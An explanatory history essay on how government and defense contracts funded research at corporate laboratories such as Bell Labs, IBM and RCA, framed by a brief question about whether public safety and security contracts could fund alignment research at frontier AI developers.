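# Government and defense contracts as sponsors of corporate research laboratories, from Bell Labs to frontier AI developers

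## What does it mean for a government to sponsor research inside a company?

A government sponsors research inside a company when a public agency pays for work by the company's own scientists and engineers, usually in the company's laboratory. American agencies did this on a large scale during the Second World War and continued through the Cold War. The armed services, the Atomic Energy Commission and later NASA paid for research at firms such as IBM, RCA and AT&T, the telephone company that owned Bell Labs. Government contracts funded a significant part of the research at every major computer company of the 1950s, according to the National Research Council's *The Organization of Federal Support* (1999), a history of public funding for computing.

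"Research" is a broad term here. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal office that counts research and development (R&D) spending, divides it into three categories in *National Patterns of R&D Resources* (2026): basic research, applied research, and experimental development, which is systematic work toward new or better products and processes. Development takes about two-thirds of all American R&D spending. Defense R&D budgets have also historically favored development, as the economist Mowery (2011) points out in *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software*, so a good deal of what the military called research was engineering.

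### The kinds of agreement

An agency can pay for research through several legal forms, and the choice depends first on whom the work is meant to benefit. Under the federal purchasing regulations, an agency signs a contract when it wants something for its own direct benefit and makes a grant when it wants to stimulate or support research for another public purpose (Giuffrida and Raiteri, 2022, *Buyers’ Workload and R&D Procurement Outcomes*). The Air Force might sign a contract for a better radar component and make a grant for work on the physics of crystals. Contracts account for about a third of the federal R&D budget.

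Under a research contract, an agency pays a company to do specified research or development for the agency's own purposes. Under a production contract, the agency buys finished goods or services, often from the company that did the earlier research. An other transaction agreement is a flexible form of agreement for research and prototypes, exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. The name comes from the 1958 law that created NASA and allowed it to enter into contracts, leases, cooperative agreements "or other transactions". Congress later gave the Defense Department similar powers, which the department used in its 2025 agreements with AI companies.

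| | Who sets the goal | Who bears a cost overrun | Who owns the results | What happens after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | The recipient proposes it, within a field the agency has chosen | The recipient, unless the agency adds money | Usually the recipient, with a license for the government | Publication and perhaps a renewal |
| Research contract | The agency | The agency if it repays costs, the company if the price is fixed | Today usually the company, with a license for the government | More research or a production contract, sometimes without competition |
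| Production contract | The agency, in a detailed specification | Usually the company, because the price is usually fixed | The agency owns the goods; the company usually keeps designs it paid for itself | Repeat orders |
| Other transaction agreement | The agency and the company, by negotiation | Negotiable; often the company, because the agency pays set sums at milestones | Negotiable | A production order can follow a successful prototype without a new competition, if companies competed for the first award |

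Of these, ownership has the most complicated history. For most of the Cold War, it depended on the sponsor. The Defense Department generally left patents with the contractor and took a free license, while the Atomic Energy Commission generally took the patents itself. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 allows universities, small businesses and nonprofit institutions to keep inventions they make with federal money, as SSTI's *Useful Stats* notes in a summary of a government audit. The act did not cover large companies, but a 1983 presidential memorandum directed agencies to treat them in much the same way where the law permitted.

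Setting the goal is also harder than it looks in the table, since nobody can fully describe the results of research in advance. A contracting officer, the official authorized to sign for the government, has to turn an abstract idea into terms a company can bid on. Giuffrida and Raiteri studied 1,970 research contracts that the Air Force Research Laboratory awarded between 2005 and 2012. To separate the effect of officers' workload from the difficulty of the contracts, they used years in which an office had extra staff because more people than expected had put off retirement. One additional officer raised the probability that a contract would produce a patent by 2.5 percentage points, against an average of roughly 9 percent. The gain came from small and inexperienced contractors, while large, experienced firms did equally well whether or not the officer was busy.

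Patents are a weak measure of research, and secret work may produce none. But the same pattern appeared in which firms later won another Air Force research contract without competition. A large laboratory can apparently manage with a vague brief, which also lets it shape the work.

### Who pays when research costs more than expected

Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays a company's allowable costs, usually plus a fee. Under a fixed-price contract, it pays an agreed sum whatever the work costs the company. For example, if an agency wants an experimental receiver and both sides expect the work to cost $10 million, they could agree on repayment of costs plus a fixed fee of $0.7 million, or on a fixed price of $10.7 million.

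| What the work really costs | Cost-reimbursement: agency pays | Cost-reimbursement: company earns | Fixed price: agency pays | Fixed price: company earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 million | $8.7 million | $0.7 million | $10.7 million | $2.7 million |
| $10 million | $10.7 million | $0.7 million | $10.7 million | $0.7 million |
| $13 million | $13.7 million | $0.7 million | $10.7 million | a loss of $2.3 million |

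If the estimate is right, the two contracts have the same result. If it is wrong, a company with a fixed price earns more when the work costs less than estimated and less when it runs over, so a sensible company will either refuse an uncertain project or add a large cushion to its price. Repaying the company's costs removes that risk, but also much of its reason to economize. The fee in the example stays at $0.7 million because American law forbids setting the fee as a percentage of actual costs, which would reward overspending. The agency's commitment is also limited. The company normally has to warn the agency as it nears the estimate, and in the last row the agency would have to choose between adding $3 million and letting the work stop.

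Under a cost-reimbursement contract, a company gets more than its fee. The government also reimburses allowable costs, which include salaries and a share of overhead. That overhead includes some of the research the contractor starts on its own initiative (independent research and development, or IRAD). The contract can therefore keep a research team together for years while adding very little to profit.

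### Why an agency would use a company's laboratory

Government laboratories could do advanced work themselves. According to the National Research Council, the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, ordered early Univac computers for other agencies and built its own machine when the order ran late. That machine, dedicated in 1950, was the first electronic stored-program computer to operate in the United States. Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, also built its own computer. The Bureau's ambitions in computing ended in the mid-1950s after it lost much of its research funding in a political quarrel over battery additives that had little to do with its engineers.

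Companies had an advantage once the military wanted things in quantity. Transistors took much trial and error to mass-produce, and by 1953, Mowery reports, the Defense Department was paying for pilot production lines at five companies. According to the economist Franco Malerba, whom Mowery quotes, Britain and its neighbors put proportionately more of their semiconductor money than the United States did into government and university laboratories, and more into research than into development, so most of their projects had no connection to a commercial use. The comparison is suggestive at best, because the American programs were also much larger, and Britain was retreating from missiles and space while the United States expanded.

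Governments have also sponsored research inside companies to keep access to skilled staff. In 1946 two engineers who had done cryptography for the Navy founded Engineering Research Associates in St. Paul, Minnesota, with business partners. The firm grew out of the Navy's wartime codebreaking organization. The National Research Council explains that the firm let the Navy keep civilian expertise it would otherwise have lost when the armed forces shrank.

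### Why a company with other income would accept

Government work has drawbacks for a company that already sells to the public. It occupies engineers who could be improving products, subjects the company's accounts to audits, and may produce results that the company has to keep secret. In exchange, the company gets work it could not justify to its shareholders. The National Research Council describes federal agencies paying for computing projects that private firms would not fund, some of which explored an expensive technology whose long-term use nobody could foresee. A purchase could also advance research. When the weapons laboratory at Livermore commissioned a supercomputer from Remington Rand in 1955, the bidding competition required transistors instead of vacuum tubes, and that requirement alone advanced the state of the art.

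The larger attraction for companies was often the production orders that could follow the research. A company that did well could expect to receive orders without competition, an expectation known as guaranteed demand. Even a less certain prospect of orders could be enough. In 1958, Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments invented the integrated circuit, which puts many transistors on one chip, with little military funding. Mowery argues that the prospect of large procurement contracts worked much like a prize and led the company to spend its own money on a product that met military needs. The military then bought heavily. Governments bought all the integrated circuits shipped in 1962 and about 10 percent of those shipped in 1978. In between, each doubling of cumulative output cut production costs by 20 to 30 percent, and prices fell enough for civilian customers to buy.

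Mowery's figures for 1959 suggest that defense purchases, which often went to new firms, mattered at least as much to the young semiconductor industry as public research money did. Newer firms received only 22 percent of federal research contracts that year but made 63 percent of the industry's sales. Any later scheme that offers research contracts with no prospect of orders therefore gives companies much less reason to take part.

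### How large the federal share has been

The federal government paid for 63 percent of U.S. R&D in 1957, 67 percent in 1964 and 47 percent in 1980, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by source of funds and performing sector*. These totals include R&D done in universities and government laboratories as well as in companies. In 2024 the federal share was about 19 percent, or $186 billion out of $993 billion, by the estimates in the National Science Board's *The U.S. Science and Engineering Enterprise in a Changing World* (2026). Federal R&D funding peaked in 1964 at 1.86 percent of the economy; NCSES's *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) puts it at 0.63 percent in 2022. Defense made up about 85 percent of the federal money around the time of Sputnik's launch in 1957 and makes up roughly half today, according to War on the Rocks' *Who Pays for America's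 Research and Development?* (2026).

The federal share of funding for R&D performed by companies has fallen much further. NCSES's *U.S. R&D expenditures, by performing sector and source of funds* puts it at 54 percent in 1957, 56 percent in 1964 and 29 percent in 1980. For 2024, NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* estimates federal payments for company research at $28 billion in 2017 prices, or about $35.5 billion in 2024 prices. Businesses performed $769 billion of R&D that year, so the federal share was about 4.6 percent. Some companies tightened their definition of R&D in 2023, so the newest totals are not fully comparable with older ones, but that change does not account for a fall from 56 percent to under 5 percent.

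Most of the decline in the federal share comes from growth in companies' own spending. After inflation, federal payments for company research fell by a little over a third between 1964 and 2024, while business funding of R&D rose about sixteenfold. If companies' own spending had stayed at its 1964 level, the federal share of research inside companies would still be about 44 percent.

The remaining money is also concentrated in a few industries. NCSES's *Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* reports that federal agencies paid for $32 billion of company R&D in 2023, of which $19 billion went to aerospace. Makers of computers and electronics received $2 billion and firms that sell scientific research services received $4 billion, which left about $6 billion for all other industries combined. Software accounted for 42 percent of all business R&D that year, according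 to the National Science Board. The government once dominated the market for computers, but it now pays for only a small share of research in the part of the economy where AI companies work.

### Alignment research, security research and commercial margin

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two kinds of safety work at these companies could attract public money, and one is closer than the other to what government agencies already want to buy.

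Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend. It includes training methods meant to give a model the right aims, and ways to check whether a model that behaves well in tests would behave well elsewhere.

Security research covers protecting AI models from theft and misuse, and testing them for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computer networks. A secure model is not necessarily aligned, since a company might guard it well against thieves and still find that it pursues the wrong aim. Some tests serve both security and alignment research.

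Commercial margin is what a company has left from its sales after costs, and the company can use it to pay for research that brings no early return. Price competition and rising computing bills both shrink this margin. A company with no margin can still pay for such research with investors' money, for as long as the investors agree.

Security research resembles what defense agencies have always bought, because an agency can name the threat and use the result. Alignment research fits that pattern less clearly. An agency that relies on AI systems has an interest in their doing what it intends, but so does every other customer, and each may prefer that someone else pay. The question is whether public contracts for safety and security research could fund alignment work at frontier developers when commercial margins do not. The Cold War laboratories provide the longest record of companies doing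 research with public money, including research the sponsor did not order.

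## What did military contracts fund at Bell Labs?

AT&T was a regulated monopoly that could recover the cost of Bell Labs through telephone rates. Bell Labs designed equipment for the telephone network, and AT&T's manufacturing company, Western Electric, built it. They divided military work similarly, with Western Electric usually signing the contract and Bell Labs doing the research and design. According to Morven, a museum in Princeton, New Jersey, the laboratory's staff roughly doubled during the Second World War, from 4,600 to 9,000. The armed services remained a major customer for the next thirty years.

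AT&T also had a political reason to take the work. Morven points out that it helped the company look indispensable when critics attacked its monopoly. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The 1956 settlement left the company whole and let Western Electric keep working for the government, but otherwise limited it to the telephone business.

### How large the military's share was

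The Defense Department funded about 25 percent of Bell's transistor research in the 1950s, and this is the percentage historians quote most often. The government paid for nearly all of Bell's missile defense work. The military share of the laboratory's whole budget is much less certain, and it rose and fell with the weapons programs, so the 25 percent figure is a poor estimate of it.

Bell Labs had about 15,000 employees in the late 1960s. *Management and Overall Approach*, Bell Laboratories' review of lessons from twenty years of missile defense, puts the number of people needed to design and develop the Safeguard system at several thousand at the peak. If most of them worked for Bell, this one weapons program occupied a fifth of the laboratory or more, but the count may well include subcontractors' engineers.

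Noll (2015) recalls in *Memories, A Personal History of Bell Telephone Laboratories* that the Research Area, the division where scientists had the most freedom to choose their problems, made up only 10 percent of Bell Labs. Most of the other employees developed or supported equipment for the telephone system and the military. The armed services could therefore have paid for a large part of the total budget while money from the telephone business funded almost all of the Research Area.

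### The transistor

The transistor is the best-known example of military support for Bell's research. The military paid for some of the knowledge behind it, though not for the invention itself. *The Transistor, Part 2* (2018), an essay on the device's origins, attributes the enormous wartime advance in semiconductor knowledge to radar, whose receivers needed crystal detectors that could handle very high frequencies. Bell's scientists took part in the radar work and returned to peacetime research with better materials and a better idea of how those materials behaved.

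AT&T paid for Bell Labs' work on the first transistors. Bell's managers expected the telephone network to need huge numbers of switches and amplifiers, though few engineers in 1947 felt an urgent need to replace the vacuum tube. Ian Ross, who later became president of Bell Labs, writes that tube technology had fully matured by then and seemed to meet every conceivable need. On December 23, 1947, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain demonstrated a working amplifier made of germanium and wires. Over the next five weeks, William Shockley worked out the principle of a sturdier design.

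Bell told the armed services about the transistor only a week before announcing it publicly in mid-1948, so that they would not have time to block the release, according to History of Computer Communications. Bell could wait that long because it had funded the work itself. Under a research contract, the sponsor would have known about the transistor from the start and would have had a much stronger claim to keep it secret.

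The armed services began paying Bell to study military uses of the transistor in 1949, after the company had announced the device, and the payments grew quickly during the Korean War. According to Thomas Misa's 1985 history, *Military Needs, Commercial Realities, and the Development of the Transistor*, the military funded about half of Bell's transistor development in the peak years of the mid-1950s, compared with an average of a quarter for the decade.

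Misa describes the Army Signal Corps, which was responsible for the Army's communications equipment, as acting much like an entrepreneur. It promoted the transistor to other parts of the military and paid for factories before there was much of a market. Western Electric ran one of the Defense Department's five pilot production lines. The Signal Corps wanted light, portable equipment and favored transistors that worked at high frequencies. Telephone engineers needed components for exchanges that were cheap and would last for decades, and weight hardly mattered to them. In 1954 Bell completed TRADIC for the Air Force, which wanted a computer small enough to carry in an aircraft. It was one of the first computers to use transistors instead of tubes. Bell's first regular electronic telephone exchange did not open until 1965.

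Bell also taught transistor technology to other companies. In September 1951 it held a symposium for the armed services and their contractors, and the following April it held another for firms that had paid a $25,000 advance on royalties for a license to make transistors. The services had good reason to encourage this because they wanted several suppliers. But defense contracts only partly explain the spread of Bell's knowledge, since AT&T was also defending itself against the antitrust suit, and the 1956 settlement required it to license its existing patents without charge. Mowery counts federal patent and antitrust policy, along with research funding and procurement, among the causes of the wide commercial adoption of such technologies.

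### From Nike to Safeguard

Missile defense was a very different kind of project because the Army ordered and paid for it from the beginning. According to *Nike Zeus*, an official history, Bell had already developed the Nike Ajax antiaircraft missile and was working on its successor when the Army commissioned a study of missile defense in March 1955. The Army was competing with the Air Force for a role in defending the country against intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which the Soviet Union was expected to have within a few years.

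Bell Laboratories' *History of ABM Development* records that the first contract for the antiballistic missile (ABM) study was worth $1.65 million over 18 months, and that the Army added $1.8 million a year later. The money covered experimental radar and missile hardware as well as the study. The Air Force then bought a separate study from Bell for about $0.5 million. Bell treated the two studies as one project, so the rival services presented the same Bell design to the same Pentagon committees, which Bell later admitted had been somewhat embarrassing.

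Many scientists in government and universities doubted that one missile could hit another traveling at 24,000 feet per second. Bell adapted a simulator it had used for the earlier Nike missiles and ran about 50,000 simulated interceptions. According to Bell, Defense Department visitors who saw the simulations stopped disputing that it could be done. Bell's first report, in December 1955, also warned that an attacker could surround a warhead with decoys, a problem that proved much harder. Air resistance would slow balloons and strips of foil, but metal rods of the right size might fall as fast as a warhead and confuse the radar.

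In February 1957 the Army made Western Electric and Bell Labs responsible for developing the complete Nike-Zeus system. The first-year budget was about $12 million, including subcontracts. Bell Labs designed many of the main components and directed 24 major subcontractors and 89 smaller ones. Douglas Aircraft designed the missile. Western Electric built the experimental equipment in North Carolina, then installed and operated it at the test sites.

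| Program | Period | Intended purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nike II study | 1955–1957 | Find a defense against future bombers and missiles | A contract to develop Nike-Zeus |
| Nike-Zeus | 1957–1963 | Intercept ICBMs, mostly above the atmosphere | Successful tests, but no deployment |
| Nike-X | 1963–1967 | Defend cities against many warheads and decoys | New radars, missiles and computers for later systems |
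| Sentinel | 1967–1969 | Protect the country against a small Chinese attack | The Nixon administration halted it after protests near the sites |
| Safeguard | 1969–1976 | Protect American missile silos first, and the population against small attacks | The Army completed one of twelve planned sites |

Zeus missiles attempted to intercept thirteen ICBMs near Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll, in 1962 and 1963. Bell counted nine successes, three partial successes and one failure. In two of the successes, Bell had planned to fire two missiles at the target and the second failed. The tests showed that interception was possible, which many experts had doubted. They did not show whether the system could cope with a large attack that included decoys, one reason the Defense Department gave for continuing development instead of deploying Zeus.

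Nike-X was meant to deal with this kind of attack. It added Sprint, a short-range missile that could be launched after the atmosphere had stripped away the lighter decoys. Sprint accelerated so fast at low altitude that its skin became hotter than an oxyacetylene flame. Nike-X also used phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically and can follow many objects at once. Bell began studying such radars for Zeus in 1960. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) credits their development to the Advanced Research Projects Agency, a Pentagon office with its own missile defense program, so Bell was probably one of several contributors.

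Safeguard reused most of this equipment. *Safeguard* (1975), a collection of technical papers on the system, describes it as the largest system development AT&T and its subsidiaries ever carried out for the Defense Department. Raytheon and General Electric supplied the radars, Martin Marietta and McDonnell Douglas the missiles, and Univac and IBM the data-processing equipment. Spinardi puts the cost at over $30 billion in 2010 dollars. Much of that money paid for manufacturing and construction or went to other companies, so research at Bell Labs received far less.

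### The research that came out of missile defense

*BMD Assessment* (1961), from the Pentagon's research office, DDR&E, listed high-powered radar transmitters as a by-product of missile defense work. These transmitters had made radar astronomy possible. A few years earlier, receiving an echo from the moon had been a remarkable feat, but by 1961 moon echoes were so strong and frequent that operators had to screen them out. Although DDR&E was defending its own program, the transmitters were a real benefit to scientists with no connection to missile defense.

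The need to distinguish warheads from decoys and other nearby objects led Bell to run broader experiments on how things behave when they enter the atmosphere at high speed. From 1962 it ran a measurement program that observed test missiles with radar, optical and infrared instruments. In 1964 it set up a panel of specialists in plasma physics, gas chemistry and aerodynamics to guide the work. The results also helped designers of offensive missiles. One radar supplied about sixty sets of data to other agencies in its last three years of operation.

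Military contracts also funded advances in computing. Bell estimated that Nike-X would need up to 30 million calculations per second, from equipment ten times as reliable as any commercial computer, so it decided to run many processors in parallel. A committee of outside experts told the Army that this design would not reach the speed Bell predicted, but in tests the speed rose almost in proportion to the number of processors, up to eight of them. Bell's semiconductor engineers also developed integrated circuits for the system, with a target of eight failures per billion hours of use. Software was harder. Bell's managers concluded that they had put too little effort into writing the requirements, and that building an early prototype of the long-range radar would have produced a better system.

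Most of this work was development for a single customer, and some of it stayed secret. Bell Laboratories (1975) wrote its project history for the Army under contract and put part of it in a separate classified volume. The test results are specific enough to be useful, but the history's claims of success deserve some caution because the company was writing for its customer and had an obvious interest in showing that it had done what it promised.

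### How Bell left missile defense

By early 1970 Bell wanted to leave Safeguard and had exchanged letters with the Army about finishing the second phase and then withdrawing gradually. The White House believed that Bell had tired of the project as it shifted from advanced technology to management and engineering, and that Bell disliked public criticism of its military work.

Two senior Bell executives gave a more troubling reason on April 9, 1970, when they told Laurence Lynn of the National Security Council staff that Safeguard would work as designed but could not perform the missions the government claimed for it. The executives, Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, and Brockway McMillan, its vice president for military development, met Lynn in the office of the president's science adviser.

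Molnar and McMillan objected that six to ten Soviet missiles could destroy the main radar at a Safeguard site and leave the American missile silos there undefended. They also argued that simple Chinese decoys, such as balloons, could force the system to wait until warheads reached the atmosphere, which would reduce the protected area to about 200 miles around each site. Missiles launched from submarines on low paths, they added, could defeat the defense of bomber bases. They conceded that an attack on the radars would require better warheads than the Soviet Union had, but they expected the Soviets to have them before Safeguard was ready.

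Henry Kissinger reported the conversation to President Nixon on April 15 in *Contractor Doubts about Safeguard* (1970). He wrote that, according to the executives, the system's "contribution to military missions will be very slight." The official copies of this memo and of Lynn's own account are in the Nixon presidential materials at the National Archives, in box 840 of the National Security Council files. *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000) gives that location and summarizes both documents. Spinardi, who also worked from the Nixon papers, quotes the same sentence, and his quotation matches the transcript in circulation.

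The White House doubted the explanation. Lynn called the executives' argument highly self-serving because it blamed everyone except Bell. He suspected rising costs, a change of attitude inside the laboratory, or a serious technical problem that Bell could see coming. Nixon guessed in a margin note that the real reasons were Bell's scientists and its fears about public relations. Kissinger found the technical points neither new nor impressive, but warned that they were "potentially devastating" coming from the company in charge of building the system.

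A hidden technical problem seems unlikely, since Bell stayed on and completed the first site roughly on schedule, and Spinardi also describes the program as running fairly smoothly. Concern about Bell's reputation is harder to rule out, and it could easily have existed alongside honest technical doubts.

The doubts were well founded. The president's scientific advisers had reached similar conclusions in December 1969. In January 1970 Kissinger told Nixon about an Army analysis in which the first phase of Safeguard saved only 20 of about 1,000 missiles from an all-out Soviet attack. The warning mattered because it came from Bell, but it came late. Lynn observed that the arguments had been public for at least a year, and Bell's own engineers had described the decoy problem in 1955. In 1965 Bell had helped the Army draw up plans for a national missile defense, which the president's advisers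 opposed.

### Why a contractor could afford to say this

Telephone income is a large part of why Bell Labs could tell the White House that its missile defense system was not worth having. Bell Labs could lose every missile contract and still have a secure budget and plenty of work for its engineers. A company that depended on the Army for most of its sales would have taken a much greater risk by saying that about its main product. As Spinardi notes, Bell also made clear that it had no interest in future anti-ballistic missile (ABM) work, so it had no production orders to protect.

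Secure outside income is not the only reason for frank criticism. The Army's own missile defense agency also criticized Safeguard's ability to protect missile silos, while promoting a different system that it wanted to develop. Bell had no comparable system to sell, which makes its criticism somewhat easier to believe.

Bell's working relations with the Army, which its managers described as open, frank and informal, probably helped as well. Bell had given the Army unwelcome advice before. In 1965, for example, it had pointed out the many limitations of a cheap defense against a simple attack. Lynn thought that public knowledge of Bell's views would "seal the fate of the program," but Molnar and McMillan gave them to officials privately in 1970, and Bell went on building the system.

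AT&T also had reasons to avoid a public fight with the White House. Regulators set its telephone rates, and the government had tried to break it up only two decades earlier. This may partly explain why Bell gave its warning quietly and withdrew gradually.

Safeguard went ahead despite the warning, but opposition in Congress and the 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union cut it down to a single site in North Dakota. The House of Representatives voted on October 2, 1975, to shut that site down, within days of the Army declaring it fully operational.

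### Telephone money and military money

Military contracts at Bell Labs paid for work on radar, computing and the physics of reentry that a telephone company had little reason to do on that scale. They also helped make the transistor practical to manufacture. The evidence for the importance of military funding is strongest in this kind of development work. Invention & Technology's *What Made Bell Labs Great* notes that people can cite Bell Labs to support almost any view of research, including the importance of military funding and the importance of private enterprise. Physics Today's *Resuscitating industrial research without monopoly money* attributes the golden age of industrial laboratories in the 1950s and 1960s partly to ample military funding, with Bell Labs as the great example.

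Bell Labs' most famous science depended much more on telephone revenue than on military contracts. The Wall Street Journal's *What Legendary R&D Organization Bell Labs Can Teach Us About Innovation* (2026) emphasizes AT&T's size and the accounting conventions that let it make huge and continuing investments in research. That money paid for the invention of the transistor and for the work of Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who detected radiation left over from the Big Bang in 1964 using a Bell radio antenna. Claude Shannon's theory of information, published in 1948, is a more mixed case because he developed some of its ideas alongside wartime research on secret communications.

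It is harder to judge whether the contracts also took engineers away from other research. Lynn wrote that missile defense had absorbed much of Bell Labs' energies for many years, which suggests that other research did lose engineers. But Bell presumably hired many of those engineers because the Army was paying for them, and without the contracts they might never have worked there.

The clearest cases of diversion involve specialists whom Bell already employed. Tube engineers from its Murray Hill laboratory helped Raytheon design long-lasting tubes for a missile defense radar. The mathematical research department supported the first missile defense study, and Robert Prim helped coordinate its work. In 1957 Prim published a method for connecting a set of points with the shortest total length of line, a problem that came up in pricing private telephone networks. The Army could draw on this expertise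 for a few million dollars because telephone customers had been paying to maintain it.

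## What did they fund at IBM and RCA?

Federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's R&D in the 1950s and about 35 percent of it in 1963, according to the National Research Council. At the start of the 1950s, IBM's main business was renting out machines that sorted and added up records punched into paper cards. By the middle of the decade, it had most of the American computer market. RCA, which made radios and televisions, did similar research for the same military sponsors, but it never became a leading computer company and left the business in 1971.

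IBM's dependence on federal money was about average for its industry. Flamm (2001), in *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research*, estimates that the government paid for perhaps 60 percent of R&D at computer hardware companies in the 1950s and roughly a third by the mid-1960s. That share fell to 13 percent in 1980 and 0.4 percent in 1997. Federal payments to IBM kept growing in the late 1960s but made up a shrinking share of its R&D funding, so the company's own spending must have grown faster.

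### Research money and sales revenue

In the 1950s, over half of IBM's domestic data-processing revenue came from two Air Force programs, the SAGE air defense system and the B-52 bomber. People often confuse this figure with the share of IBM's R&D that the federal government funded. The revenue figure comes from *Historical Narrative* (1980) by Mancke, Fisher and McKie, and is based on IBM's sworn answers to questions from the court. IBM's lawyers used this history as evidence in the government's antitrust suit against the company.

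"Data-processing revenue" here means income from computers, excluding punched-card machines. It covers building and maintaining finished computers as well as designing them. A company could earn most of its computer revenue from the Air Force and still pay for most of its research itself, so the revenue figure cannot confirm or replace the R&D figure.

IBM's *An atomic bomb kicked off the biggest computing project in history* puts SAGE alone at 80 percent of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. That share is consistent with "over half" for the whole decade because IBM had few commercial computers to rent before 1955 and many afterward.

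Mancke, Fisher and McKie attribute IBM's success to excellent management, an argument that was useful to a company accused of monopoly. Their figures on government revenue are easier to believe than their praise for IBM's decisions, because the figures do not support that argument.

The government's part in IBM's four best-known military projects of the decade varied a great deal:

| Project | Who paid | Known amounts | Staff | What IBM learned | Commercial use |
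|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 701 "Defense Calculator" | IBM paid for development; mostly defense customers rented the machines | $15,000 a month per machine | Most of one laboratory; no headcount | Building identical computers in series | The 701 itself, then the 704 |
| B-52 bombing computer | Air Force | No separate figure | No figure | Probably military electronics manufacturing | No clear descendant |
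| SAGE | Air Force | Over $500 million to IBM | About 300 in 1953, and 7,000 to 8,000 at the peak | Core memory, real-time computing, mass production | 704, 705 and the Sabre airline system |
| Stretch | Mostly IBM, with Los Alamos and the National Security Agency | $3.5 million from Los Alamos, later cut; $25.4 million in development costs | No figure | Transistor circuits and how to manufacture them | 7090, 1400 series and System/360 |

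### The 701 and the B-52 computer

Some IBM engineers had worked on military electronics before the company sold any computers. During the Second World War, a few served in the Navy's laboratory for codebreaking machines in Dayton, Ohio, including Ralph Palmer, who later led IBM's move into electronics (Flamm, *Military Roots*, 1988).

When the Korean War began in 1950, IBM's chairman, Thomas Watson Sr., wrote to President Truman to offer the company's help. His son, Thomas Watson Jr., told managers that the offer was not limited to existing products. Two of them, James Birkenstock and Cuthbert Hurd, spent much of that year visiting the Pentagon and defense contractors to ask what IBM could do. Hurd had come to IBM from an Atomic Energy Commission laboratory and knew how slowly scientists worked with punched cards. He concluded that one general-purpose computer could handle most of the calculations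 the agencies described.

Many people at IBM opposed the idea. Sales and engineering executives doubted that more than a few customers would ever pay for such a machine, and they feared that it would take money from research on punched-card equipment. According to History of Computer Communications, Watson Sr. at first thought computers would have no effect on IBM's business. Watson Jr. approved the project anyway. Hurd later testified that the name "Defense Calculator" helped because it made the computer sound like a special wartime job that didn't threaten the main product line.

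IBM developed the 701 at its own expense because it expected demand. Defense agencies and companies signed 30 letters of intent at a proposed rent of $8,000 a month. When IBM finished the detailed design and raised the rent to $15,000, all but six withdrew. IBM still decided to build 19 machines, in part because it had assurances that the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories would each take at least one, according to the National Research Council. Renting out all 19 would have brought in about $3.4 million a year.

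IBM learned to build computers in series with the 701. Earlier large computers usually had to be assembled in the customer's computer room. IBM packaged the 701 in boxes that fit through a standard door and into an elevator. After the first customer installation in spring 1953, it shipped about one a month, faster than any competitor. Customers soon found civilian uses for the machine. General Motors used its 701 for engineering and for pension calculations in labor negotiations.

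IBM also paid for its first great commercial success, the smaller 650. The sales and product planning departments forecast no rentals at the proposed price. Other staff forecast 250, including 50 for work related to defense supply, and IBM eventually built about 1,800. Public money may still have contributed to the 650. The machine stored data on a rotating magnetic drum, and in 1949 IBM had gained access to the drum patents of Engineering Research Associates, which had developed much of its drum technology for the Navy.

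The B-52 project came out of the same visits to the Pentagon. IBM helped design and build analog computers for the bomber's bombsights. An analog computer represents numbers by physical quantities, such as voltages, while the 701 and its successors used digits. Evidence about the project is limited, and Mancke, Fisher and McKie combine its revenue with SAGE's and give no separate cost or staff figures. The work presumably gave IBM practice in making electronics to military standards, but IBM's commercial computers owed much more to SAGE and Stretch.

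### SAGE

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, the Air Force asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to develop a defense against Soviet bombers. MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory for this work in 1951. (The National Research Council says it was founded in 1956, but by 1952 the laboratory was already talking to companies about building computers for the system.) The laboratory designed the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), which sent radar data over telephone lines to computers. The computers tracked aircraft across North America and helped officers direct fighters toward intruders.

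MIT already had an experimental computer, Whirlwind, that could respond to events as they happened. The Navy had spent about $3.6 million on it, and the Air Force spent another $13.8 million. MIT's engineers had built Whirlwind so they could keep changing it, but the Air Force needed dozens of reliable copies. MIT considered RCA, Raytheon, Remington Rand, Sylvania and IBM for the job and chose IBM in October 1952.

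Jay Forrester, who led the Whirlwind project, thought IBM had more sense of purpose than its rivals and closer ties between its research, factories and maintenance staff. Hurd, who discussed the choice with Forrester, testified that MIT chose IBM mainly because it could mass-produce a reliable system. MIT decided before IBM had installed a 701 for any customer, so SAGE went to a company that already looked like the strongest manufacturer.

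The work then moved from research to production in under a year. In April 1953 the Air Force gave IBM a contract for detailed design, in September it asked for two prototypes, and in February 1954 it ordered the computers in quantity. IBM had no production line for such machines. It started development in a former necktie factory in Poughkeepsie, New York, then bought 200 acres in nearby Kingston for a new plant.

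About 300 people worked full time on SAGE at the end of 1953. At the peak there were 7,000 to 8,000, including those who installed and maintained the machines. Each site had two computers that together weighed 250 tons and contained 55,000 vacuum tubes, according to MN Computing History's *IBM in the Computer Era*.

The National Research Council estimates that IBM built 56 SAGE computers and earned over $500 million, or about $9 million for each. IBM gives the same count but a price of $30 million each, which would total almost $1.7 billion. The higher price may include equipment from other contractors. Either total is a minority of SAGE's full cost, commonly put at $8 billion or more, because the program also paid for radars, buildings, telephone links and software.

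IBM's managers wanted the SAGE contract but worried about it. They had barely finished designing the 701, 702 and 650, and SAGE would take some of their best engineers. They also feared that the government might cancel the program after IBM had built the factory. The company's treasurer asked whether a computing error could bring down an American plane.

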